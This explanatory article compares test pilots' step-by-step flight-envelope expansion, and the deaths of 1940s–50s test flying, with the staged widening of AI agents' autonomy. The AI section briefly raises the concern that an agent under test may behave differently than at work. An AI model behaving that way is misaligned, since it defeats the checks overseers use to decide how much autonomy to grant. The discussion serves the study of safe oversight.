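# Flight-test deaths, step-by-step envelope expansion, and the staged widening of AI agents' autonomy

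## Flight envelopes, AI agents and the comparison between them

Flight testing is how engineers and pilots find out how an aircraft behaves in the air and where its limits lie. Many test pilots died doing this work in the 1940s and 1950s, as jet and rocket engines pushed aircraft to speeds and altitudes nobody had reached before. Flight testing became a discipline in which a team widens an aircraft's permitted speeds, altitudes and loads through a planned series of flights, each going slightly beyond what earlier flights have shown to be safe. Test crews call this envelope expansion.

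Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do something that looks similar. They let AI systems do more of the companies' own work, such as writing software, with less human supervision, often before customers get the same system. How similar the two practices are depends on details, and explaining those details requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### What test pilots do

Léon Lemartin signed a contract as Louis Blériot's test pilot in August 1910, and systematic test flying began a few years later, during the First World War. A test pilot flies planned manoeuvres, records what the instruments show and how the aircraft felt to fly, and brings both back to the engineers. In the CAA of NZ's *Test Pilot Approvals* (2018), guidance from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, the test pilot is the link between the people who design an aircraft and the pilots who will later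 use it. The job includes a duty to record a failed test point as a failure, whatever the commercial pressure for a good result. (A test point is one planned condition, such as a given speed and height, at which the crew takes measurements.)

Experimental flying tests what nobody yet knows about an aircraft, such as how a new type behaves on its first flight, in its first stall, or in its first dive past some speed. Production flying checks each new copy of an established type as it leaves the factory. In acceptance flying, a pilot from the air force or airline buying the aircraft does a similar check before the customer takes it over. Production and acceptance pilots know how the aircraft should behave and look for deviations, while an experimental pilot has only predictions to go on.

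British rules sort test flights by what the crew will do in them. Under the UK CAA's *Appendix XII*, which covers flight-test crews, Category 1 includes the first flights of a new type and any flight to "determine or expand the flight envelope". Production checks that stay within the limits of the aircraft's manual are Category 3. The category determines how much training and experience the crew must have. The accompanying guidance, the UK CAA's *GM No 1 to Appendix XII*, gives an example in which the category depends on the aircraft. A crew testing a modified terrain-warning system has to fly low, towards high ground, or both. In a light aircraft, this can count as Category 4, the mildest class, because light aircraft ordinarily fly that way. In a heavy airliner, the same flight is Category 2.

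The guidance calls for special experience for production flying too, because new aircraft of a familiar type can fail in ways that no manual describes. A pilot who dies on a factory check flight and one who dies in a first supersonic dive may both be recorded as test pilots, so any count of test-pilot deaths depends on which kinds of flying it includes.

The age of the design also matters. Paul Dye, a retired NASA flight director who builds his own aircraft, writes in Kitplanes' *The Envelope, Please* that the owner of the 1,500th copy of a popular kit aeroplane has little reason to pull six times the force of gravity to prove the wings will hold. Someone flying a new design has much more to find out.

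### The flight envelope

In the loose sense, an aircraft's flight envelope is the limit of what its design can do. It can be drawn as a boundary around every combination of speed and height at which the aircraft can hold level flight. On a graph with speed along the bottom and height up the side, the area inside the boundary looks roughly like an upside-down U. For one jet fighter, the area might extend a little past the speed of sound at sea level and reach a peak at about 52,000 feet.

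Testers use the term more strictly, to mean the speeds, heights and loads at which a crew is allowed to fly the aircraft. Designers can calculate the whole U before the first take-off. The testers' envelope starts as a small area inside it and grows as crews fly.

Each edge of the envelope marks a different limit. The left edge is the low speed at which the aircraft stalls. As an aircraft slows, its wings have to meet the air at a steeper angle to get the same lift, until the smooth flow breaks away from the top of the wing and much of the lift is lost. Thinner air requires more speed, so this edge leans to the right with height. At the top edge, the engine has no power left for climbing.

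At the right-hand edge, the danger is too much speed. In level flight, drag sets the limit, but in a dive gravity adds to the engine's thrust and can carry the aircraft past it. One danger is flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration of the wing or tail, driven by the airflow, that can destroy an aircraft in seconds. The pilot may also lose control, either because the control surfaces stop working as expected or because a fast roll in a long, heavy-bodied aircraft sets off violent pitching and yawing, which engineers call inertia coupling. Near the top of the U the two sides converge, and at some heights only a narrow band of speeds separates the stall from the shaking that comes with flying too fast. Pilots call this region the coffin corner, because a turn or a gust can be enough to take the aircraft outside that band on either side.

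Structural load needs a third quantity that the graph leaves out. The load factor is lift divided by weight, n = L/W, and pilots express it in g: level flight is 1 g, and a hard turn or pull-up is more. The aircraft in Big Bend Community College's *Operational Limits*, a training page for student pilots, has a limit of 4.4 g, past which structural damage is possible. The most lift a wing can make grows with the square of its speed, so the highest load factor a pilot can reach at speed V is

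n_max = (V / V_s)²

where V_s is the stall speed in level flight. This wing can first make 4.4 g at 134 knots, which implies a stall speed of about 64 knots. Below 134 knots, a pilot who pulls too hard stalls the wing before overloading it. Above 134 knots, the wing can make enough lift to damage the aircraft.

Designers also leave a reserve beyond the limit load. *Operating Within the Envelope Part 1*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), puts the ultimate load, at which wings and engines begin to come off, 50% above the limit load, or 6.6 g in this case. A margin is the measured or predicted distance between the present condition and the one at which failure begins, so an aircraft pulling 3 g has a margin of 3.6 g.

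### Mach number and the speed of sound

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air at high altitude, so the same speed is a higher Mach number there than near the ground. In the spring of 2026 the X-59, an experimental jet that NASA hopes will show that supersonic flight can be quiet, reached about 627 mph, which NASA (2026) gives as Mach 0.95. At sea level on a mild day, 627 mph would be about Mach 0.82.

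According to NASA, the density of the air around an aircraft stays constant below roughly 250 mph. At higher speeds, some of the aircraft's energy goes into compressing the air, and the forces on the aircraft change. This happens because a moving wing sends out pressure changes at the speed of sound. If the wing is slow, they travel well ahead of it, and the air begins to part before the wing arrives. Near Mach 1, they cannot get ahead of the wing, so they pile up into a shock wave, a thin front across which the pressure jumps.

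Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so an aircraft at Mach 0.8 may already have patches of supersonic flow. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, shock waves form and drag climbs above about Mach 0.7 to 0.8. Engineers use "transonic" for the range around Mach 1, where subsonic and supersonic flow mix, and "supersonic" for all speeds above it.

NASA explains the "sound barrier" as only an increase in drag, while the Commission calls it a real barrier in the early days of transonic flight. The two accounts are compatible on drag, since it did rise and more powerful engines overcame it. But test pilots also had trouble controlling their aircraft. Shock waves move the lift backwards along the wing and disturb the air reaching the tail, so an aircraft in a fast dive could drop its nose while the pilot's pull on the stick did very little. Good handling at Mach 0.75 could therefore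 be a poor guide to handling at Mach 0.85.

### AI agents, autonomy and internal use

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer) or a browser. Today's agents are usually built around a language model.

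Suppose a programmer has to fix an invoice page that prints the wrong date for customers abroad. At first she uses a coding agent for suggestions. It proposes changed lines and she copies in the ones she likes, so by the definition above it is barely an agent yet. Later she lets it edit the files itself, but it waits for her approval before each change or command. Some months later, she writes a paragraph of instructions at the end of the day and goes home. The agent edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again for hours, and she looks at the result in the morning.

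The agent's autonomy has grown, though the model could be identical at all three stages. Autonomy here means how much the agent may do, for how long and with what access, before a person checks its work. It is a permission, like the testers' flight envelope, and people can set either one wider than the machine can safely handle. Access matters at least as much as working time. An agent that works all night on a spare copy of the code can do less damage than one that has ten minutes and the password to the live customer database.

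Researchers like to grade this sort of thing in levels. Sheridan and Verplank did it with a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea machines, and the car industry has its levels of driving automation. For agents, Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), use the role left to the user:

- an operator directs every action;
- a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point;
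- a consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it;
- an approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission;
- an observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

The programmer who approves every edit is below the approver level on this scale. Once she goes home, she is an approver if the agent will stop and wait for her, and an observer otherwise. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approvers from losing focus and giving meaningless approvals.

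Other scales number their levels differently, so a level number means little unless the scale is named. Collaboration is level 2 for Feng and colleagues but level 3 in a scale by Morris and colleagues that appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels, numbered from zero, based on how authority is split between person and machine. Feng and colleagues put two existing research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at observer level, the top of their scale, whereas Jovanović and Campbell, whom *Defining AI Agents* cites, held in 2025 that nobody was yet operating a fully autonomous agent. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions, since an agent can do its whole job unattended and still not meet a definition that requires it to perform every task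 without oversight or control.

Internal use means a developer using its own AI models for its own work, often before releasing them. If the programmer works for the company that makes the agent, the code it fixes overnight may be part of the tools her colleagues will use to train the next model. The large developers now work this way every day.

### What the two practices have in common

Both practices are forms of staged exposure, which means letting a hazard reach people or systems in growing amounts, with each increase allowed only after a check.

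The X-59, a recent example from aviation, first flew in October 2025 with one pilot aboard. For the second flight, NASA (2026) planned to begin at about 230 mph and 12,000 feet, conditions repeated from the first flight, and then try 260 mph at 20,000 feet. The pilot, Jim Less, described going up in "small, measured chunks". On 5 June 2026 he took the aircraft past the speed of sound, to about Mach 1.1, with a chase aircraft flying close by to observe (NASA, 2026). Cameron (2026) reported in *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone* that the X-59 reached its targets of Mach 1.4 and about 55,000 feet a week later. NASA plans to fly it over American towns and collect residents' reactions only after a further phase of flights to measure its sound.

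An AI developer can follow much the same sequence. Its own staff use a new model first, on the company's own code and computers, then selected customers get it, and then the public. Exposure can grow at the same time through more users and more autonomy for each agent, just as in aviation it can grow through more people flying a type and a larger permitted envelope.

Whether the comparison reaches further than this outline turns on four questions.

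1. Is there a margin to measure? "Slightly beyond what is safe" has a meaning only if someone can say how far away the failure is. NASA fitted strain gauges throughout the X-59 to record the forces on its structure, and a stress engineer can set such readings against the load the structure should bear. A developer can count the hours an agent works alone. It would also have to know what those hours are bringing the agent closer to, and in what units.

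2. Does warning come before failure? Many aircraft shake before they stall, and the shaking is a precursor, a measurable change that appears before a failure and gives warning of it. An abrupt limit is a boundary past which behaviour changes suddenly with little or no precursor, and small steps give much weaker protection there, since the last safe step looks like all the others. For agents, the matter is whether small lapses show up before large ones, and whether an agent under test behaves as it does at work.

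3. Who is harmed when a step goes wrong? The test pilot sits inside the experiment, has trained for it and has agreed to it. People on the ground have not. The supervisor of an AI agent is in no physical danger from a bad edit, so what counts is which systems the agent can reach, who owns them, and whether the harm stays with the company that chose to take the step.

4. Who can forbid the next step? Testers use stopping rules, conditions fixed before a test that end it or bar the next step, and a stopping rule needs somebody with the power to enforce it against a team that would like to carry on. Aviation regulators hold some of that power but not all of it. The CAA of NZ approves each test pilot, for instance, yet may leave a manufacturer's plan for its development flights without formal approval. For AI agents, the corresponding matter is whether anyone besides the developer can say no,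 and whether that person would know in time that there was a step to refuse.

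## How many test pilots died in the 1940s and 1950s, and why deaths later fell

No complete count of the test pilots who died in the 1940s and 1950s seems to exist. Only a few partial figures survive, compiled for different purposes and covering different groups of the dead. One much-repeated figure, 62 deaths at a single American base in nine months of 1952, conflicts with the others and is probably wrong as usually stated.

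### The count at Muroc

The US Army Air Forces flew America's first jet in 1942 at Muroc, a dry lake bed in the Californian desert. By 1951 the base there, renamed Edwards Air Force Base, had become the centre of American flight research. *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), the base's official history by the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, reports that at least 13 people died in 1948 and describes the surviving records as "very incomplete".

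Thirteen is therefore a minimum, and it covers a single year that the historians picked out as particularly tragic. They give no figures for the years on either side. The count also includes people who were not pilots. Captain Glen Edwards, for whom the base is now named, died that June in a YB-49, a jet bomber that was nearly all wing. Four other men died with him, some of them engineers. Howard Lilly, who had died a month earlier, was the first pilot at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA, which became NASA) to die on duty. His engine's compressor failed and severed his control cables.

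### The British ministry's count

A British minister gave a year-by-year answer. In June 1950 Barnett Janner, a Member of Parliament, asked how many test pilots and crew in the Ministry of Supply's employment had died during tests since the war. The ministry ordered aircraft for the armed forces and ran the government's own test airfields. George Strauss, the minister, gave these figures, printed in Hansard (1950), the official record of Parliament:

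| Year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1945 (from 1 July) | 12 |
| 1946 | 3 |
| 1947 | 2 |
| 1948 | 8 |
| 1949 | 5 |

That makes 30 deaths in four and a half years, 12 of them in the first six months. Strauss did not explain the high figure for 1945. Much wartime testing was still going on that summer, but with numbers this small, the loss of one or two large aircraft with full crews could also account for it.

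In his answer, Strauss counted "staff employed by my Department" who died in aircraft accidents "during tests of all kinds". This includes engineers and observers as well as pilots. On any ordinary reading it excludes manufacturers' employees, although Strauss did not say so, and manufacturers' own pilots usually made the first flights of new British aircraft. It is less clear whether he counted air force officers on loan to the ministry's airfields. The number of British test pilots who died in those years could be well above 30, or close to 30 if most of the ministry's dead were other crew.

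### The claim of 62 deaths in nine months

*Neil Armstrong's X-15 flight over Pasadena*, in Smithsonian magazine, says that 13 test pilots died at Edwards in 1948 and that 62 pilots died there during nine months of 1952, or about seven a month. It gives no source for either number. The first looks like the Air Force's "at least 13 fatalities" with "at least" dropped and all the dead described as test pilots.

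The second is very hard to reconcile with *Test Pilots*, a 1995 Los Angeles Times report which, citing the base, puts the number of military and civilian test pilots killed there since the late 1940s at about 55. If both figures were about test pilots, more of them would have died in nine months of 1952 than in the entire period of more than 45 years that includes those months. The base's historians also singled out 1948 as a terrible year, which they would hardly have done if nearly five times as many test pilots had died there four years later.

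The explanation may lie in the magazine's wording, which calls the 13 "test pilots" but the 62 only "pilots". In 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea and training fighter pilots in a hurry, and trainees crashed often. The 62 could have started as a count of trainees and lost that label as people repeated it. Tom Wolfe's *The Right Stuff*, the 1979 bestseller about test pilots and the first astronauts, could have spread the number. This account of the number's origin is conjecture.

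The claim that one test pilot died every week has even less evidence to support it. *A Look at the Mercury Seven*, a popular article on Flashbak, gives one version, that there seemed to be a funeral every week and that a quarter of the test pilots of the 1950s died. At one death a week, the base would have reached its total of about 55 in little more than a year. Even in 1948, recorded deaths at Muroc averaged one every four weeks.

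The "quarter" figure is probably a garbled version of a real statistic about career Navy pilots. In *The Right Stuff*, Wolfe cites a military doctor's article in a medical journal for the claim that, as late as 1970, a career Navy pilot had a 23% chance of dying in an accident, not counting combat deaths. The figure covers the whole careers of ordinary Navy pilots, many of whom landed on aircraft carriers at night. Spread evenly over twenty years, it comes to about 1.3% a year. Test pilots may well have run a higher risk, but this figure doesn't measure it.

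Wolfe's first chapter explains why people remember the period as a time of constant funerals. It follows Pete Conrad, a young Navy pilot and later an astronaut, and his wife Jane through the deaths of seven colleagues. Three came from his squadron in Florida, and four died around the Navy's test pilot school in Maryland. One of those four died in a test dive. Of the other three, one lowered the flaps too late on a landing approach, another lost control in a landing turn when something broke, and the third passed out at 20,000 feet because a connection was missing from an oxygen hose. So even among people training to be test pilots, many of the deaths came from ordinary flying accidents. In *Other Voices on Chuck Yeager*, the Flight Test Center's history office considered Wolfe's portrait of the Edwards pilots of the early 1950s somewhat exaggerated, but did not dispute any death figure.

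### Why nobody can give a death rate

Measuring how dangerous the work was requires dividing the number of deaths by the number of pilots or flights. Thirteen deaths in 2,000 flights would be a much worse record than thirteen in 20,000. Neither the Air Force's history nor Strauss's answer gives the number of pilots or flights, so we cannot calculate a death rate for Muroc in 1948 or for the British ministry's staff.

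Dividing the 55 deaths by the number of graduates of the Air Force's test pilot school at Edwards would not give the risk for any actual group of people. The Los Angeles Times reported that the school had produced 2,124 graduates by 1995, so the result would be 2.6%. But the graduates include navigators and engineers, many of them went to work elsewhere, and some of the dead were company pilots who may never have attended the school.

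Flight testers do use accident rates among themselves. In *Demanding Safety First Before the Testing Begins*, a talk for a flight-test safety audience, Ken MacGillivray remembers aiming for about 3.5 or 4 accidents per 10,000 flying hours and considering 5 bad. These figures were targets, and they count accidents rather than deaths. The American services normally quote accidents per 100,000 hours, so he may have overstated the rate by a factor of ten.

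The X-15 is a rare case where both the number of flights and the number of deaths are known. Twelve pilots flew this rocket aircraft between 1959 and 1968, reaching more than six times the speed of sound. Smithsonian magazine counts 199 flights. One pilot, Michael Adams, died on the 191st flight, in November 1967, when his aircraft went into a spin at more than five times the speed of sound and broke up. Another, Jack McKay, was badly hurt in an emergency landing in 1962, according to the website This Day in Aviation.

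One flight in 199 ended in a death (0.5%), and one pilot in twelve died (8%). Neither rate is a reliable estimate of the underlying risk, because each rests on a single death. If every flight had carried the same chance of killing the pilot, one death in 199 flights would be statistically compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a chance anywhere between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 36. This was one of the best-documented test programmes of its time, and the uncertainty for the late 1940s is far greater.

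### Why the work was so dangerous

During the Second World War, fighter pilots in steep dives sometimes passed 500 mph and entered the transonic range, where they could lose control or their aircraft could break apart. Jet engines would soon take pilots to these speeds routinely, and engineers knew very little about flying at them.

Wind tunnels, the engineers' main tool on the ground, failed at speeds near Mach 1, the speed of sound. In a wind tunnel, engineers hold a model still and blow air past it. The air speeds up as it squeezes through the gap between the model and the tunnel walls, so as the speed in the tunnel nears Mach 1, the air in the gap reaches the speed of sound first. After that, a stronger fan cannot speed up the air upstream of the model, and shock waves around the model spoil the measurements. This effect, called choking, left engineers without good data from a little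 below Mach 1 to a little above it, and some theorists thought that drag might rise without limit as an aircraft approached the speed of sound.

Designers had to work from what they knew about slower aircraft. America's first jet bomber prototype, the XB-43, was a piston-engined bomber converted to jet power. The YB-49 in which Glen Edwards died was likewise a jet version of a propeller-driven flying wing.

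Engineers could measure little of what happened to an aircraft in flight. On the XP-59A, the first American jet, they recorded at most about 20 quantities. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, they measured the force on the pilot's stick with a modified fish scale, and the pilot switched on a camera in the gun bay to photograph a panel of instruments. There was no telemetry to radio readings to the ground, so engineers had to wait for the aircraft to land before they could look at the film.

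Even so, the XP-59A programme had no serious accident. The early engines often cut out in flight, but a pilot who could not restart one could glide down almost anywhere on 44 square miles of flat, hard lake bed. Poor instruments become dangerous when an aircraft is also entering unfamiliar conditions, and the XP-59A was disappointingly slow, which kept it out of the worst of the transonic range.

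Pilots were testing many new aircraft at once and had to discover each type's flaws. More than 40 types had made their first flights at the base by the middle of 1951, and at least 47 made theirs there during the 1950s. The Air Force was also in a hurry, and the F-86 fighter entered service just 16 months after its prototype first flew. Scott Crossfield, who arrived as a NACA test pilot in 1950, called the base "an Indianapolis without rules". By 1951, evaluating a new aircraft took eight phases, run by different organisations and often at different airfields.

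The DH.108 combined several of these dangers. Starting in 1946, the British manufacturer de Havilland built three by attaching swept-back wings to the body of its Vampire jet fighter and leaving off the horizontal tail. Swept-back wings delay the rise in drag near Mach 1, but designers had almost no experience of controlling a fast aircraft with such wings and no horizontal tail.

On 27 September 1946 Geoffrey de Havilland, the founder's son and the company's chief test pilot, took the second DH.108 up to practise for an attempt on the world speed record. It broke up over the Thames Estuary at close to Mach 0.9. Investigators concluded that the nose had begun pitching up and down so violently that the loads broke the structure. Eric Brown, a naval test pilot, later experienced the same pitching in another DH.108 and recovered. He thought being short had helped save him, because the motion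 would have thrown a taller man's head against the canopy.

In September 1948 John Derry dived the third DH.108 past Mach 1. That aircraft crashed in February 1950, killing Stewart Muller-Rowland. Investigators suspected a fault in his oxygen supply. The remaining DH.108, built for low-speed research, crashed that May during stalling tests, killing its pilot, George Genders.

All three aircraft crashed and killed their pilots, but only de Havilland's certainly broke up at the high-speed edge of the envelope. Genders died at the low-speed edge, and Muller-Rowland's death may have had nothing to do with aerodynamics. None of the three deaths should be in Strauss's figures, because de Havilland worked for the company and the other two died after the last year Strauss covered.

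### How far deaths fell

The total of about 55 deaths at Edwards implies a large fall, although the Los Angeles Times did not break it down by decade. It averages a little more than one death a year from 1948 to 1995. If even half of the 13 or more people who died in 1948 were pilots, that year had over five times the average, and most later years must have had far fewer deaths.

The total does not show when deaths fell, and prominent test pilots kept dying through the following decade. Iven Kincheloe, the first pilot to climb above 100,000 feet, died in July 1958. Joe Walker, who had flown the X-15 higher than anyone else, died in June 1966 when, according to NASA, the wingtip vortex of a large XB-70 bomber caught his F-104 fighter. Adams died in 1967.

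It helps to split the number of deaths into parts:

deaths = test flights × accidents per flight × deaths per accident

Deaths could have fallen because test flying became safer or because people did less of it. Each of the usual explanations involves one of these causes.

**Testing fewer new types** of aircraft reduces the number of risky flights. This cannot explain any fall in deaths during the 1950s, because new types arrived at Edwards at least as fast then as in the 1940s. It is a much better explanation for the later fall, when air forces began to buy fewer types and keep them longer. The B-52 bomber, whose prototypes the Air Force tested in the early 1950s, is still in service. If a base goes from 47 first flights in ten years to about ten, deaths could drop by more than three-quarters even if no flight became safer.

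Ejection seats reduce deaths per accident but not the number of accidents. Part of the groundwork was done at Muroc, where the air force doctor John Stapp rode a rocket sled to violent stops to find out what a body could stand. Doctors had put the limit at about 18 g. By the Air Force's account, Stapp survived 48 g in 1951. But a seat has to suit the emergency. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *This week in Edwards history* (2017), Kincheloe's F-104 lost its engine on take-off and his ejection failed. The seats in early F-104s fired downwards, as a former student at the test pilot school recalls in Smithsonian magazine, which made them almost useless to a pilot just off the runway. The manufacturer later changed them to fire upwards.

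Around 1950, NACA engineers found that slots in wind tunnel walls relieved the choking of airflow near the speed of sound, which gave designers transonic data before an aircraft's first flight. The American fighters of the mid-1950s benefited from these better tunnels and from early computers and simulators, but every one of them still arrived at Edwards with serious faults. The F-102 could not pass Mach 1 in level flight until its makers reshaped the body. The F-101 and F-104 could pitch up suddenly at steep angles of attack and enter spins that pilots could rarely stop, and several aircraft crashed before engineers had a remedy. Better tunnels probably prevented some deaths, but they did not reveal every dangerous fault before flight.

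**Simulation.** Pilots can rehearse a flight on the ground, and engineers can look for trouble in the calculations. Whether this saves lives depends on the simulation being right and on people acting on it. In April 1962 Armstrong took an X-15 to 207,500 feet to check, among other things, a device meant to limit g forces. On the way down he held the nose up and waited for the limiter to cut in, as it had in the simulator. It never did, and the aircraft climbed again. For the X-2, a rocket aircraft, simulations and wind-tunnel tests correctly predicted severe instability near Mach 3, but its pilot still died in 1956.

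The same Armstrong flight also shows the limits of telemetry. Controllers on the ground could see from his readings that he was not turning, and they told him to turn hard left, but the air was too thin for his control surfaces to work. He flew past the base towards Los Angeles, turned round once he was low enough, and glided home. Telemetry is probably more useful between flights and early in a manoeuvre, when engineers still have time to stop.

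Deaths fell partly because engineers learned to predict dangers, which made later pilots less likely to discover them by accident. In October 1954 Walker lost control of the X-3, a slender jet, and managed to recover. The plane carried many instruments, so NACA engineers had a record of inertia coupling, the same problem that was then killing F-100 pilots. They traced it to aircraft that carried most of their weight along the body and little in the wings, and recommended changes that worked for the F-100 and for later designs. After that, designers could check for the problem on paper.

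Training and management changed as well. The Air Force moved its test pilot school to Edwards in 1951 and required applicants to have a solid engineering background. In 1958 it replaced the eight phases with three categories and planned to involve its own testers earlier. MacGillivray's talk describes a group of very good pilots with a dreadful accident record and credits determined leadership with improving it greatly.

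### How much credit stepwise testing deserves

The invention of stepwise testing cannot explain why deaths later fell, because testers were already using it in the deadly years. According to NASA (2023), the Army Air Forces and NACA planned to increase the X-1's speed in increments until it passed Mach 1, which no aircraft had yet done in level flight. Pilots from Bell, the manufacturer, took the X-1 to Mach 0.8. The Air Force pilot Chuck Yeager then went on in steps and reached Mach 1.06 on his ninth powered flight, in October 1947. The worst recorded year for deaths at the same base came immediately afterwards.

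More programmes may have started using the method. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, crews at Muroc after the X-1 worked very methodically in the research programmes, which the Air Force usually ran with NACA, but most of the flying was rushed evaluations of aircraft that the Air Force might buy. If the 1948 death rate per flight was higher in the rushed evaluations, that would be decent evidence for working in steps. The historians do not divide the deaths this way, and the records may be too incomplete for anyone to do so.

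Stepwise testing could not have prevented every death, because it protects against trouble that grows as an aircraft flies faster or higher or maneuvers harder. Lilly and Kincheloe had engine failures, Muller-Rowland may have lost his oxygen, and Walker was flying close to another aircraft. Smaller steps in speed would not have saved any of them. Stepwise testing is meant to prevent deaths like de Havilland's, but it would have helped him only if the pitching had been mild enough at a slightly lower speed for someone to notice it and turn back.

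The X-1 is the best evidence for stepwise testing. In 1947 nobody had reliable wind-tunnel data for speeds just below and above Mach 1, so each flight was the main source of information on whether the next would be safe, and the X-1 reached Mach 1 without a death. But it also carried about 500 pounds of recording equipment, more than any other aircraft of its time, and engineers would have learned much less from each flight without it. The programmes that went well adopted small steps and good measurement together, and better wind tunnels, ejection seats and simulators followed within a few years. It is reasonable to believe that stepwise testing reduced deaths from loss of control and structural failure, but nobody can say by how much or separate its effect from that of the instruments it relied on.

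## How a new aircraft's limits are widened step by step

A flight-test team widens an aircraft's envelope by repeating one cycle. Engineers predict how the aircraft will behave at a condition nobody has flown yet, and a pilot flies it there while instruments record what happens. The team then compares the recordings with the prediction and decides what to try next. How well this cycle protects the pilot depends largely on how good the predictions and measurements are.

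### Predictions and ground tests

The work begins long before the first take-off. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Cessna Model 408 SkyCourier Revisiting a Classic Configuration*, a speaker explains that Cessna's engineers start on a mathematical model for flutter as soon as they have design data. Engineers measure the forces on a scale model in a wind tunnel. Once the real aircraft is built, they load it to see how far the wings bend, and shake the whole structure to find its natural vibration frequencies. They use each result to correct the calculations while the aircraft is still on the ground.

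The corrected figures then go into a simulator. *Flight Research* (Thompson, 2000) describes how NASA's flight research centre at Edwards did this in the 1960s and early 1970s. Milton Thompson had been a research pilot there and drafted the account in about 1974. Nobody at the centre was surprised when a real aircraft's stability or response to its controls differed from the prediction by 25 to 30%. To allow for such errors, the team changed the simulator's figures by as much as 100 to 200%, first one at a time and then in combinations, and looked for cases the pilot could not handle.

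Thompson spent two to three hours a day for at least a year in the simulator for the M2-F2, a wingless research craft that got its lift from the shape of its body. The work revealed a pilot-induced oscillation, a swinging motion that the pilot's own corrections make worse. The team found two ways to recover from it, and pilots later needed both in flight.

Simulators, though, have traditionally left out realistic bending and vibration of the airframe, according to Hashii and the engineer Randolph Thompson in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, which describes Air Force and NASA practice at Edwards. A pilot could rehearse every manoeuvre of a flutter test without the simulated wing ever vibrating dangerously. Hashii and Thompson expect better modelling to change this.

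### The starting envelope

The first flights cover a small, low-risk part of the intended envelope, fast enough to avoid a stall and slow enough to avoid flutter. The X-59 made its first flight with its landing gear down and reached 230 mph, about a quarter of its target speed (Aviation Week, 2026).

The main goal of a first flight is to return safely. Thompson's team treated measurements as secondary and had the pilot try out the landing configuration, including backup control modes, at a safe height. The pilot would have to land at the end of every later flight, so the team wanted to find any landing problems first.

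Builders of light aircraft follow a similar order. Paul Dye, in Kitplanes, recommends testing controllability in normal flight first, then taking basic measurements such as stall speed and rate of climb, and only then exploring the edges of the envelope. American rules require an initial test period of perhaps 25 or 40 hours for a home-built aircraft but leave its contents largely to the owner. Dye complains that many owners fly the same hour 40 times, so nearly all their experience comes from one small area of the envelope.

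### Flying a test point

At each test point the crew carries out a fixed set of actions. In the flutter tests described below, the crew steadied the aircraft at the test condition, recorded the structure's response to ordinary turbulence for 30 seconds, shook the structure artificially for 60 seconds, and then accelerated to the next point.

The test plan fixes the order of the tests. Jespersen's *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach* gives a typical example, in which the pilot flies low-g points before high-g ones and makes small control movements before large ones. Tests go from lower to higher *perceived* risk, so the quality of the order depends on how well the team understands what is dangerous. Early on, the team also has little freedom to postpone one kind of test in favor of another. A manufacturer's account in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Test Plan/Card Creation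 and Approval* describes a rigid mix of flutter, control, engine and systems tests when a new aircraft begins flying, because each new speed could cause trouble in any of these areas.

Teams also choose a path through the envelope. Thompson's group picked the gentlest route it could find towards higher Mach numbers, checked stability and control along it, and then moved on to other angles and air pressures.

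During high-risk tests, engineers on the ground monitor the readings by radio to check that the aircraft stays inside its test limits. On some tests they also predict the results at the next test point while the aircraft is still in the air. Pilots also need practice. Hashii and Thompson note that a pilot who repeatedly misses a difficult manoeuvre has to keep flying it, gets tired and frustrated, and becomes more likely to overload the aircraft by accident.

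### Comparing, then deciding

Before the team moves to the next test point, each reading must be within limits and agree with the prediction, because the team will rely on that prediction at the next point. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that strain gauges on a wing read 5% more than expected at 80% of the maximum permitted load. The wing is in no danger at 80%. But if strain keeps rising in proportion to load, it will reach its limit at about 95% of the maximum load, so the team needs to understand why the reading was high before it goes on.

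On the first flight of the HL-10, another wingless craft, Thompson's group found the pitch controls more powerful than predicted. Before the second flight, the engineers changed the gearing between the stick and the control surfaces, which fixed the problem. They also updated the simulator after every flight, so the next prediction started from the latest measurements.

Some decisions need a longer halt. Hashii and Thompson mention planned "stop and consider" points, for example between tests at 80% and 100% of design limit load. They suggest using the halt to ask what the team has learned, partly because people leave during long programmes and take their knowledge of early lessons with them.

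The M2-F2 accident shows that good measurements don't prevent a crash if the team fails to act on them. The team had seen an oscillation in the simulator, and it appeared on the first flight and again on a later one with a different experienced pilot. Thompson admits that the team should then have stopped flying and gone back to the wind tunnel, but it carried on without changing the aircraft. On the sixteenth flight, a third pilot met the oscillation on his final approach. He recovered, but the oscillation had taken him off course to an unmarked part of the lake bed, where he could not judge his height, and he landed with the gear up. He permanently lost the sight of one eye. Engineers rebuilt the craft with an extra fin, and it then flew well.

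### Flutter and damping

Flutter is the best example for studying how a team measures how close it is to a failure. A wing can vibrate by bending up and down and by twisting. Each pattern of vibration, called a mode, has its own natural frequency. At low speed the air takes energy out of these vibrations, so a wing that hits a gust shakes briefly and settles.

As speed rises, the airflow can begin to link the wing's bending and twisting. A twist changes the angle at which the wing meets the air, and so changes the lift. If the twist comes at the right moment in each cycle, the extra lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, and the vibration takes energy from the airflow. At the flutter speed, the vibration gains as much energy as it loses, and above that speed it grows.

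Engineers use the damping ratio, written ζ, to describe how quickly a vibration dies away. A ratio of 1 means a displaced structure returns to rest without swinging past its resting position. Wings in flight have much lower values, often a few hundredths. At zero the vibration never dies away, and below zero it grows. At −0.02, the vibration of a wing moving back and forth 15 times a second would become about 6.6 times larger every second.

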